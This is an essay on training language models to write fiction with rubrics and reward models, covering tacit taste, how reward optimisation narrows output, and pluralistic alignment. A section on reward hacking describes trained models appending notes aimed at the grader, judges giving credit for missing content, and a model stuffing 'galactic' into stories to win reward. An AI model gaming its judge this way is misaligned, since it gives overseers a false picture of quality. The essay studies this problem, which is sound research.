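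Defenders of a single rubric can point out that examination boards apply one marking scheme to whole countries. The comparison is imperfect, because pupils can write however they like after the exam, while reward training changes how the model writes from then on. Defenders can also answer that readers who dislike one model can use another or pick up a book. This argument is stronger, but it depends on developers having different tastes, and several current rubrics draw on the same creative-writing syllabus. Tastes also change, and Nguyen observes that a backlash usually follows once a preference becomes dominant. A fixed rubric will keep rewarding the old preference until someone rewrites it.

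The best defense of a single stated standard is that someone has to choose one. Crowds, reward models and expert panels all favor some kinds of writing over others, and a standard that is stated openly can at least be challenged. This is a good argument against having no standard, but not against having several.

### Three claims about ranking

Arguments for a single standard often conflate three claims: some writing is better than other writing, some judges are better than others, and one ranking fits all good writing. Hume accepts the first two but, on the most natural reading of his essay, denies the third.

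The two editors show how that is possible. Suppose the judge also marks a third story about the mother's house, in which the man's name changes twice and the prose is flat and wordy, and gives it 2 for imagery, 2 for economy and 3 for plot. It scores 2.3 under either editor's weights, while the other two stories score 5.9 and 7.4. Because it has the lowest mark on every criterion, it would come last under any weights that penalise none of them. So some writing is better than other writing, and a judge who put this story first would be worse than either editor. Yet the editors rank the spare and ornate stories in opposite orders, and nothing so far gives a reason to prefer one editor's weights. The first two claims therefore can't entail the third, because here they hold and the third doesn't.

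The example doesn't rule out that there is a correct way to weigh imagery against economy that nobody has found yet. But that claim needs its own argument, and more cases like Milton and Ogilby won't provide one, because they involve works of very different quality.

Developers who use the usual training formula assume the third claim in practice, whatever they believe about taste, because fixed weights rank all the stories for a prompt in a single order. A small edit can break even the tie at 6.65 under the editors' averaged weights. If the writing model trims a few words from the spare story and its economy mark rises from 9 to 9.1, the story's reward becomes 6.685 and it beats the ornate one. The first editor would still prefer the ornate story, 7.4 to 5.92.

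## Can taste be written down as criteria?

The two editors know what they value and can assign weights to it, which many readers can't do. Those readers know within a page whether they like a story, but the reasons they give would also fit plenty of stories they dislike. In *LiteraryTaste*, people's stated preferences did little to help predict their choices.

Philosophers call this kind of understanding tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." The sociologist Harry Collins adds that some tacit knowledge belongs to groups, whose members learn norms by taking part, and that these norms change too often for anyone to write them down. Tacit knowledge can matter even where written rules exist. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites food-safety inspectors who applied the same written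 code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

If taste in fiction is partly tacit, even a careful rubric will miss some of it. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much.

### Programs, criteria and choices

The CreativePreferences dataset covers 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, with 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are all decisions that people had already made, such as editors' picks, acceptances and votes. Most of the 317 million come from totals of votes, likes and similar reactions, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions.

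For each task, they compared three ways of predicting which texts had succeeded. The simplest uses programs that check features such as paragraphing. The second adds written criteria. An LLM judge scores each text on these criteria, and a trained model combines the scores. For predicting votes on stories, the most useful criteria included rhythm that holds up when read aloud and small tensions that keep the reader turning pages. The third way, called the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, much like a reward model. One version also takes the criteria scores as input, and the researchers report whichever version predicts better.

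They score each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the AUC with written criteria. Some tasks are hard for every predictor, which leaves little room for a gap, so the researchers also calculate the share of predictable preference that the criteria capture:

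share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people reply to story ideas with stories, the criteria scored 0.665 at predicting readers' votes and the full model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria captured 57% (0.165 / 0.292) of what the full model could predict and missed the other 43%.

### The results for fiction

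| Task | Kind of choice | Programs | With criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigleaf Top 50 | Magazine pick | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | No gap |
| Royal Road magazine | Magazine pick | 0.510 | 0.624 | None | |
| Kindle Scout | Book deal | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.792 | 84% |
| Royal Road deals | Book deal | 0.554 | 0.566 | 0.486 | |
| r/WritingPrompts upvotes | Community vote | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
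| Royal Road followers | Community vote | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 66% |
| Posts on four Reddit forums | Moderators' removals | 0.551 | 0.606 | 0.889 | 27% |

For Wigleaf's annual list of very short fiction, a guest editor picks 50 stories from a longlist. The criteria predicted these picks slightly better than the full model did, so there is no articulability gap. But neither did much better than guessing, so this doesn't mean the guest editors' taste is easy to write down. Every story on the longlist had already impressed one editor, and a guest editor with 50 places may have to leave out stories that are just as good.

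The magazine run by readers of Royal Road, a site for serial fiction, had only 26 winners in the data, too few to train a full model. Spangher and colleagues have also collected Reddit awards and are gathering contest results, but they haven't scored either, so the study has no findings yet on fiction prizes.

The evidence on book deals is thin too. On Kindle Scout, authors posted excerpts from unpublished novels and a publisher chose which to acquire. The full model was tested on only about 60 excerpts, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.63 to 0.94, includes the criteria's 0.744, so the two may not differ. For Royal Road, the researchers inferred deals from authors removing chapters, which an exclusive contract often requires. The full model did no better than guessing there, perhaps because those deals depend on things like marketing reach that don't appear in a serial's opening chapters.

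The gap is largest for moderators' removals, but that figure combines forums with different rules. When the researchers fitted the criteria to one forum, r/books, the AUC rose to 0.837. For Royal Road followers, the LLM judge did poorly on test items with known answers, so a weak judge could explain some or all of that gap.

That leaves the votes on r/WritingPrompts as the only strong evidence of an articulability gap in fiction. Taste in jokes was easier to describe. On Reddit's r/Jokes, criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes.

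### How much of the gap is taste?

Upvotes depend not only on the prose but also on when a story appeared, how many people saw it and perhaps who wrote it. The researchers balanced the successful and unsuccessful stories for length, but they had no record of authors, so the full model may have learned to recognise popular regulars by their style.

To see how much the full model relied on irrelevant cues, they listed 70 story features that they considered spurious and removed their influence from its scores, which lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. Comparing this with the criteria's unchanged 0.665 raises the share captured from 57% to about 70%. The correction may go too far, because deciding which features are spurious is partly a judgement about taste, and the 70 include staccato paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation, which readers may well care about. The majority in *LiteraryTaste*,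 for example, disliked fragmented sentences.

The gap could also exist because the researchers missed some good criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria in rounds, drawing partly on 53,413 criteria that people had written for rubrics, professional guides and forum rules. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for story votes from 0.607 to 0.665, and by then adding more criteria was making little difference.

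They then estimated the value of the criteria they hadn't found, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and let G be the improvement from the search so far. The criteria already found account for a share 1 − μ of what the search tends to propose, so they have added G / (1 − μ) per unit of that share. If the missing criteria are no more valuable per unit, they can add at most

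G × μ / (1 − μ)

For story votes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the missing criteria could add about 0.009. That would raise the criteria's score to 0.674, still well below the full model's score even after the correction for spurious features.

The estimate assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. To test this, Spangher and colleagues cut their searches short at 30 different points, calculated the limit at each, and checked whether the rest of the search added more than that. They write in a footnote that the limit held at all 30, but by the count in their appendix it held at only 18. Most of the failures came early, and for story votes the limit held from the fourth round on. The method can't rule out one very valuable criterion that the search almost never proposes, but to close the gap on story votes, that criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much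 as the best round did.

I find this fairly convincing evidence that more criteria of the same kind wouldn't help much. It is weaker evidence that readers can't explain their taste, because nobody asked the people who voted to explain their choices. No fiction expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might have thought of something the automated search couldn't. Spangher and colleagues claim only that the other explanations they tested don't account for the gap, not that the gap is tacit knowledge.

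The study also covers only shared preference. It treats each outcome as the sum of what programs can check, what criteria can describe, what only the full model can learn, and a remainder that combines noise with personal taste. If half of a forum's readers prefer the spare story about the late mother's house and half prefer the ornate one, the two stories would get about the same number of votes, and the disagreement would be counted in the remainder. A small articulability gap therefore doesn't show that a rubric suits individual readers.

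### Choosing stories by their criteria

Spangher and colleagues also tested picking stories by criteria alone. For each prompt, they had 18 AI-written candidates, from three models under six sets of instructions, along with stories by people. The criteria-based predictor and the full model each ranked all of these stories.

On average, the full model's top-ranked piece was at about the 70th percentile when ranked by the criteria, while the criteria's top-ranked piece was at about the 60th percentile when ranked by the full model. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They conclude that emphasising the stated criteria loses preferences the criteria leave out, while relying on the full model loses less of what the criteria reward.

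When taste is written down as criteria, rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice might be lost. Across 7,236 generated stories, the full model tended to reward these qualities, while the criteria tended to reward escalation, payoff and dialogue. For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue.

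A story picked at random would land at the 50th percentile on average, so the stories chosen by the criteria still did slightly better than chance in the full model's ranking. Choosing by criteria seems to miss much of what the full model scores highly, but not to select against it. The asymmetry is also partly built in, because the full model can use the criteria as well as things it has learned that they don't cover. No person judged these AI-written stories, and the researchers didn't train a writing model on either ranking.

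### Learning from professional edits

If criteria miss part of taste, a developer can try to learn it from what skilled writers do. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and the same paragraphs after expert editing. Each edited version counted as better than its draft, and each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10. The best model learned only from these comparisons and scores, without a checklist.

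The model was right 74.3% of the time on a benchmark that averages five sets of comparisons. It scored 99.8% on the set that compares human writing with AI writing, but a commercial AI detector scored 100% on the same set, so that result may show only that the model can spot AI prose. Without that set, its average falls to about 68%. Where people wrote both passages, it scored 67.3%, the same as GPT-4o with five examples. On votes by the public, it scored 51.0%, which is no better than guessing. Every other model also scored low on those votes, but several did better than this one, and the best reached 59.6%.

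A test with nine professional writers was more encouraging. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts and used the reward model to select the best. The writers ranked that version against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The model's selection had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The model's preferences matched the writers' in 66% of comparisons, rising to 72.2% when its scores for the two versions were more than a point apart. The drafts included non-fiction and marketing, but the model's selection also came first for fiction.

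The researchers recruited these professionals through the mailing lists of top Master of Fine Arts programmes in the United States, and describe the people who edited the training paragraphs as students on such programmes. The model may therefore have learned the taste of one kind of writing course, which would also help explain why it predicted the public's votes so badly.

### Learning from experts' reasoning

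In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 100 written explanations of expert judgements. They began with a rubric of six main qualities, each split into smaller ones, but abandoned it because annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but couldn't say which rubric item explained the problem. They collected the explanations through interviews instead, in which a questioner pressed an expert on each judgement until the reasoning was explicit.

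They tested the result on 20 pairs of options for decisions in a story, such as how a character responds. They measured how much the context favoured the better option over the worse one in the model's probabilities. The average rose from 14.37 to 23.94 after training, while a similar test on 20 factual questions showed no significant change.

This is weak evidence. Zou and Xu tested seven versions of the model, saved at different stages of training, and chose which one to report by p-value and effect size. That version had a p-value of 0.041, and only one of the other six had a p-value below 0.05. All seven improved on the literary questions, but they came from the same training run, so they aren't independent confirmations.

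Training also made the model assign lower probabilities to real passages from published fiction. Zou and Xu argue that a language model reads and writes with the same probabilities, so better literary judgement should carry over to its writing. By that reasoning, the drop counts against their method, although they attribute it to training on a narrow set of texts. They didn't have anyone judge stories the trained model wrote, and they didn't compare it with a model trained on a rubric. The method may work, but this experiment can't show that it captures more taste than a checklist.

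### Do rubrics assume that criteria are independent?

Zou and Xu also object to rubrics on mathematical grounds. They argue that scoring qualities separately and adding up the results assumes the qualities are statistically independent, whereas in fiction a character's psychology affects the plot, and the plot affects the tone.

Adding weighted scores doesn't require the criteria to be independent. If every story with vivid imagery also had a strong atmosphere, a developer could still add the two scores, though this would count the same strength twice. Independence would matter if the scores were probabilities to be multiplied, but a rubric's reward doesn't estimate a probability.

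A weighted sum assumes that an extra point for one quality is worth the same whatever the other scores are, which can easily be false. Suppose an editor prefers lush imagery in a slow story but plain prose in a fast one. Given two slow stories that differ only in imagery, the lusher one scores higher only if imagery has a positive weight. Ranking the plainer of two such fast stories higher requires a negative weight, so no single weight can match both preferences. Zou and Xu are therefore right that a weighted sum omits interactions between qualities, though they are wrong about statistical independence.

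The problem is fixable in principle. A rubric can include a criterion such as "imagery that suits the pace", or a judge can read all the criteria and give one overall mark. Spangher and colleagues tried several more flexible ways of combining their criteria scores, including decision trees and formulas with interactions between pairs of criteria, but none improved the predictions. In their data, at least, the articulability gap doesn't seem to come from how they combined the scores.

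### Prediction or inspection

Written criteria predict votes on r/WritingPrompts somewhat less accurately than the full model does. The researchers had each predictor pick the best human-written story for a prompt, and the full model picked a story that readers had favoured about six percentage points more often than the criteria-based predictor did. When the two picks differed, the full model's was the readers' choice about 1.5 times as often as the other.

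The full model gives a developer a score that is very hard to question. Spangher and colleagues tried to name what the model had learned by examining its internal features and by asking two people what the stories with the largest gaps had in common. Nothing they found closed more than 0.025 of the gap. A writer of fables can object to "show, don't tell" in a rubric, but has nothing comparable to object to in a trained model.

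A model of choices can also learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing. In an early version of the Wigleaf task, the researchers took the winning stories from live websites and the others from an archive. A simple word-frequency model scored 0.80, apparently because the two sources left different traces in the text. When the researchers took every story from the archive, the model's score fell to 0.54.

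Even when a model works well, people can't tell from using it whose choices it learned. Chakrabarty and colleagues later wanted their model to judge better human writing, so they added paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and paragraphs that Master of Fine Arts students had published in literary magazines, all scored 7.5. They call the 7.5 a design decision. These additions build a small canon into the reward, and outsiders know about it only because the researchers reported it.

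Developers who train a model on people's choices between texts could publish who made the choices, which texts they compared and what they were asked. Readers could then dispute the choice of judges, though still not the model's reasons. A developer could also train on written criteria, use a model of people's choices as a check, and have people read the stories on which the two disagree most. Those readers would sometimes find a fault that the rubric had missed, and sometimes a bad habit that the model had learned from its judges.

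## What happens to a model's writing when one rubric is optimised?

If slightly more readers want plain prose than ornate prose, training on their average preference can produce a model that writes almost nothing but plain prose. This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### From 60% of readers to 98% of stories

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the writing model close to its starting point. Training then maximises

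average reward − β × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes text y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and both averages are over the texts the trained model writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets the price of moving away. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

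At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) has the same value for every text. Otherwise, training could do better by moving probability from texts where this value is low to texts where it is high. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

so the new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation in full.

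Suppose 60% of readers want plain prose and 40% want ornate prose. The starting model writes each half the time, the reward for each style is the share of readers who want it, and β is 0.05. The old probabilities cancel, and the ratio of plain to ornate stories becomes exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.05) = e⁴, or about 55 to 1. About 98% of the output is then plain. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Plain stories per ornate story | Share of output that is plain |
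|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The share of plain stories in the output matches the share of readers who prefer them only when β is about 0.5. At lower values, plain stories make up more than 60% of the output because writing only plain stories earns an average reward of 0.6, while a 60/40 mix earns 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A narrower majority can have the same effect if β is smaller. With 52% of readers on one side and β at 0.01, the ratio is again e⁴.

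Reward models can strengthen the effect. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that when a Bradley–Terry model supplies the reward, the ratio is the readers' own ratio raised to the power 1/β. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At a β of 0.05, the 60/40 split becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to a rubric. When three editors averaged their weights, the ornate story about the dead mother's house scored 6.9 and the spare one 6.4, a gap of 0.05 when the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the model started out writing the two kinds of story equally often, a β of 0.05 would make 73% of them ornate. A β of 0.01 would make 99% ornate and 1% spare, even though the weights of the editor who prefers spare prose count for a third of the average.

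Researchers disagree about why the output narrows. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, because a single number controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its output is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The table supports the second view, since weakening the penalty makes the output narrower. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, all the probability goes to the single highest-scoring text.

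Real training runs may stop well before they reach this optimum. The size of β also means little unless the scale of the rewards is known, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a β of 0.04 kept rubric-trained models close to the untrained one, although the table would suggest a large change. The formula is therefore better for showing which way training pushes a model's writing than for predicting what a particular model will write.

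### Habits from before the rubric

The formula also multiplies by the old probability, so the result depends on how often the starting model wrote in each style. If it wrote ornate prose 99% of the time, the same rewards and a β of 0.05 still leave about 64% of its output ornate, even though most readers want plain prose. If it never wrote in one of the two styles, no reward can introduce that style. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) discusses this limiting case.

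Most developers start rubric training from a model already trained as a chatbot, and there is good evidence that such models already write within a narrow range. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base version had only learned to predict text. The second had also learned to imitate example answers, the third had been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the fourth had been trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers cut off 3,353 human-written stories at four points and had each version write five continuations from each point.

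They measured the continuations by computer. One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics, since people often dwell on one subject and then jump to another. A classifier labelled the emotion in each sentence, and a third program measured style. These are the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*:

| | Human endings | Base version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
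| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

An obvious objection is that training toned the writing down, as an editor would tone down an overwrought draft. Li and colleagues reply that the final version is more muted than human writing and further from it in emotion than the base version was, but their own figures don't support this. Conflict was 27 points above the human level before the extra training and 12.5 points below it afterwards, and surprise and curiosity also moved closer to the human level. Neutral sentences were about 16 points away from it both times.

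Their other answer is better. The final version's continuations differ most from the *New Yorker* stories, which professional editors worked on. The continuations also vary much less by source. Across *The New Yorker*, a set of workshop stories and a self-publishing site, the share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity varied by 17.8 points in the human endings and by only 3.3 in the final version's.

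Preference training seems to cause part of the narrowing. Across five continuations of the same opening, variety of style was 17% lower than the base version's after imitation training, and about 60% lower after training on preferred and rejected answers. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because preference training has the same optimum. The final stage changed little. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of a fiction rubric, and Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the endings felt flat.

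Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found repetition that is visible without special measurement. They collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using bare prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2%. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in a collection of recent English novels. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

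Hamilton and Mimno then searched the public training data for OLMo 3. The data used after the initial training on web text included 78,958 stories, and only 3.9% of them contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples the model was trained to imitate, 8.0% in the preferred answers and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair, so their count doesn't show that people or judges favoured lighthouse stories. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs wouldn't train the model to write about them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, and towards the safest stories. If they are right, models write about lighthouses more because of this caution than because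 of anyone's taste in fiction.

Still, the formula shows that with β at 0.05, a reward advantage of only 0.26 would raise stories containing these words from 3.9% of the output to 88%. This is a rough illustration, because 3.9% is the share of training stories containing these words, not the model's starting rate.

A rubric can leave a model's habits in place without rewarding them. If all eight stories for a prompt feature a character named Elias, any credit or penalty for him cancels out. Western story patterns that the model may have learned earlier can persist for the same reason.

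### A test of rubric training itself

To isolate the effect of rubric training, researchers need to compare a model before and after it, with no other training in between. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with two sizes of Qwen3. They used 17,444 writing prompts, each with its own weighted rubric, and the model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They did not penalise the trained model for diverging from the starting model.

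They also tested their own method, RISE-RL, which is meant to help the model explore. Early in training, it finds up to five important criteria that the model keeps missing and adds them to the prompt as hints. The model writes eight more texts with the hints. RISE-RL keeps those that score higher on the full rubric than the average text written without hints, and trains the model to write them without the hints. Later the hints stop, and ordinary rubric training continues.

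The researchers tested the models on a benchmark of practical writing tasks and on CreativeWriting-V3, the 32-prompt EQ-Bench fiction test. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the fiction.

| | Starting model | Rubric training | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, practical writing | 56.1 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| Smaller model, fiction | 40.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Larger model, practical writing | 63.2 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
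| Larger model, fiction | 64.9 | 64.9 | 71.0 |

Ordinary rubric training greatly improved practical writing but did not change the larger model's overall score for fiction. That unchanged score could hide changes in style. By criterion, rubric training raised the scores for following instructions (from 15.95 to 16.66) and emotional complexity (from 11.98 to 12.54), but lowered those for elegance and natural flow. Faults also increased, with purple prose rising from 7.82 to 8.84 and overwrought writing from 8.38 to 9.71. This increase is striking because, according to Surge AI, the EQ-Bench grader has itself rewarded piled-up metaphors.

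One possible explanation is that many rubric criteria are easier to meet by adding something, such as an image or a feeling, than by leaving something out. But RISE-RL used the same rubrics and training judge, and its stories scored lower on both faults than the starting model's. So the rubrics didn't make purple prose inevitable, and how the model searches for high-scoring stories seems to matter too.

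To measure variety, Hou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro sets of six stories per prompt and asked which set was more diverse. RISE-RL scored 5.8% higher than the smaller starting model. The gain is small, roughly 0.2 points on a scale where one point means "slightly more diverse". No people judged variety or quality. The repeated evaluations also used a single trained version of each model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

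This experiment isolates rubric training from earlier training, but it can't separate the taste in the rubrics from the quirks of the judge that applied them.

### What only the judge wanted

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. For fiction, "true quality" has to mean something like the average reader's opinion. Training can then go wrong by satisfying the majority of readers and ignoring the rest, or by exploiting the judge's biases and producing writing that no reader wants.

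An example in *RISE-RL* looks like the latter. The prompt asks for part of a gladiator's day, without a combat scene. The starting model adds nothing after its story. The rubric-trained model includes a fight, then appends a word count and a note explaining how the story "weaves in the political context" and uses sensory detail. RISE-RL's version also has a fight, and ends with a longer list of its smells, sounds and themes. These notes are useless to a reader but could well help with a judge that checks off criteria. RISE-RL's version still got the highest score of the three. A single prompt doesn't show how common such notes are.

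Experiments in medicine show that a judge can reward an answer for content it lacks. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When the researchers trained a model with these judges, its reward rose while its scores from three stronger judges fell.

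A better judge only partly solves the problem, because the rubric may leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A fiction rubric probably leaves out more than a medical one.

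The most extreme case in fiction involves a reward model rather than a rubric. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories that a reward model would score highly. The reward kept rising, but the stories' score on the EQ-Bench fiction test peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

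It is hard to tell whether "galactic" comes from a weakness in the reward model that training exploited or from a taste that training exaggerated. The people whose choices trained the reward model may have liked science fiction slightly more than other genres. The formula shows how training can turn a slight preference like that into a rule. But a reader who wanted a ghost story would not have chosen the result.

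Baldo and colleagues reduced the damage by having another model read samples of the stories every five steps and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to reward. With these penalties, the final score was 60.5. But the other model chooses which habits to penalise, so the reward also reflects that model's taste.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how to detect exploitation by having a stronger judge from another model family score the same texts throughout training. If the training judge is merely generous, the gap between the two judges' scores stays constant. If the gap grows, the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. This works less well for fiction, where a growing gap could also mean the two judges have different tastes.

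A more direct experiment, which none of these studies includes, would train two copies of the same model with the same judge and prompts, one on each editor's rubric weights. If one copy became ornate and the other spare, the weights would be responsible. If both started adding notes for the grader, the judge would be the more likely cause. If both kept writing about lighthouses at the old rate, that habit would have come from the starting model.

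### The case for a narrower model

A developer could accept that training narrows a model's writing but argue that most users are better off. In the 60/40 example, a model that always writes plain prose pleases 60% of readers, while one that varies its style to match the readers' proportions pleases only 52%. Someone who asks for one story without saying what they like is more likely to get one they enjoy from the narrower model.

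The reply is stronger when disagreement is mostly noise. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data they used, and that much of this was probably random error. Favouring the majority then works like a vote and removes mistakes rather than minority tastes. Without repeat judgments from the same readers, it is unclear how far this applies to fiction.

But the advantage disappears if readers can choose between drafts. Suppose each reader gets two independent drafts and is satisfied if either is in the style they prefer. The model that writes 60% plain prose satisfies 76% of readers, and the one that writes 98% plain prose satisfies 61%. The narrower model also fails the same 40% of readers almost every time. Even readers who enjoy a story like "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" may not want another like it the next day.

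Developers can also reward variety directly. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that one number controls closeness to the starting model and another controls variety. With the right setting, a model that initially wrote plain and ornate stories equally often would come to write them in proportion to readers' 60/40 preferences. In practice, they found that a setting between this and ordinary training worked best, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far. GX-Chen (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, instead rescales the rewards so that every kind of high-scoring text keeps a substantial probability.

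There is some evidence that a model's writing can become more varied without getting worse. In *Policy Split*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems in two modes, one of which also earned reward for less predictable output. In that mode, its stories used more varied wording than the original model's, and GPT-5 scored them higher for creativity (62.5, up from 57.7) and originality (55.3, up from 48.6). The instruction that switches the mode on asks for unusual perspectives, which might have helped by itself, although Yao and colleagues report that it barely changed the output of a model without the training.

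Anyone who rewards variety also has to define it, and the definition can miss what readers care about. Yao and colleagues measured overlap in wording, which is a poor measure of how much plots differ. Hou and colleagues told their judge to look for differences in expression and ignore changes of name or place. Six stories about Elias in his lighthouse could score well with that judge if each had a different voice.

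## Can a reward represent disagreement instead of averaging it?

A reward for variety can make a model's stories differ from one another without covering the differences in readers' tastes. For example, a model could write six varied stories that are all ornate, which wouldn't help a reader who wants plain prose. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to build AI systems that serve people with conflicting values and preferences, start from the disagreement between people.

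In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable.) A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

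These definitions fit advice and opinions better than fiction. One long answer can describe several views, and Lake et al. (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that chatbot training already pushes models towards longer answers that combine the content of several shorter ones. A story can't easily combine views this way. Alternating plain and ornate paragraphs would probably please neither of the two editors, so the Overton form in fiction has to mean separate drafts. One model might be able to write them all, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives.

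Steerability is easier to apply to creative writing. A steerable model writes the story about the late mother's house in spare or ornate prose, depending on which the reader asks for. Steerability doesn't help readers who don't say what they want.

Taken literally, distributional pluralism means matching what people would write, so a model matched to Reddit hobbyists would abandon plots as often as they do. A developer probably wants to match what people enjoy reading instead. Sorensen and colleagues say distributional pluralism may help with creative work, but they warn that for many open-ended requests there may be no data on how often people give each answer.

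### One score for the loved and the merely acceptable

Suppose readers rank three stories about the mother's house: the spare one, the ornate one and a conventional one. Half rank them spare, conventional, ornate, and the other half reverse that order. Everyone ranks the conventional story second, while the other two are each ranked first by half the readers and last by the other half. But because readers split evenly on every pair, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives all three stories the same reward.

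Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. When a Bradley–Terry model learns from different people's pooled choices, and every pair of texts is equally likely to come up, it ranks texts by their Borda count, a voting score that here means a text's average chance of beating another text. In the example, that chance is one half for each story.

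The Borda count also does not measure how strongly readers prefer one story to another. Suppose 60% of readers give a plain story 7 out of 10 and an ornate one 6, while the other 40% give the plain story 2 and the ornate one 9. The plain story wins 60% of the votes, but the ornate story has the higher average mark, 7.2 to 5.0. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who trains on votes may therefore not maximise readers' average enjoyment.

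Keeping the exact vote shares, rather than only the majority's verdict, is of limited help. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can express a split vote only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A 60/40 vote for the plain story becomes a gap of about 0.41, the same as if every reader thought that story very slightly better and sometimes chose the other one by mistake.

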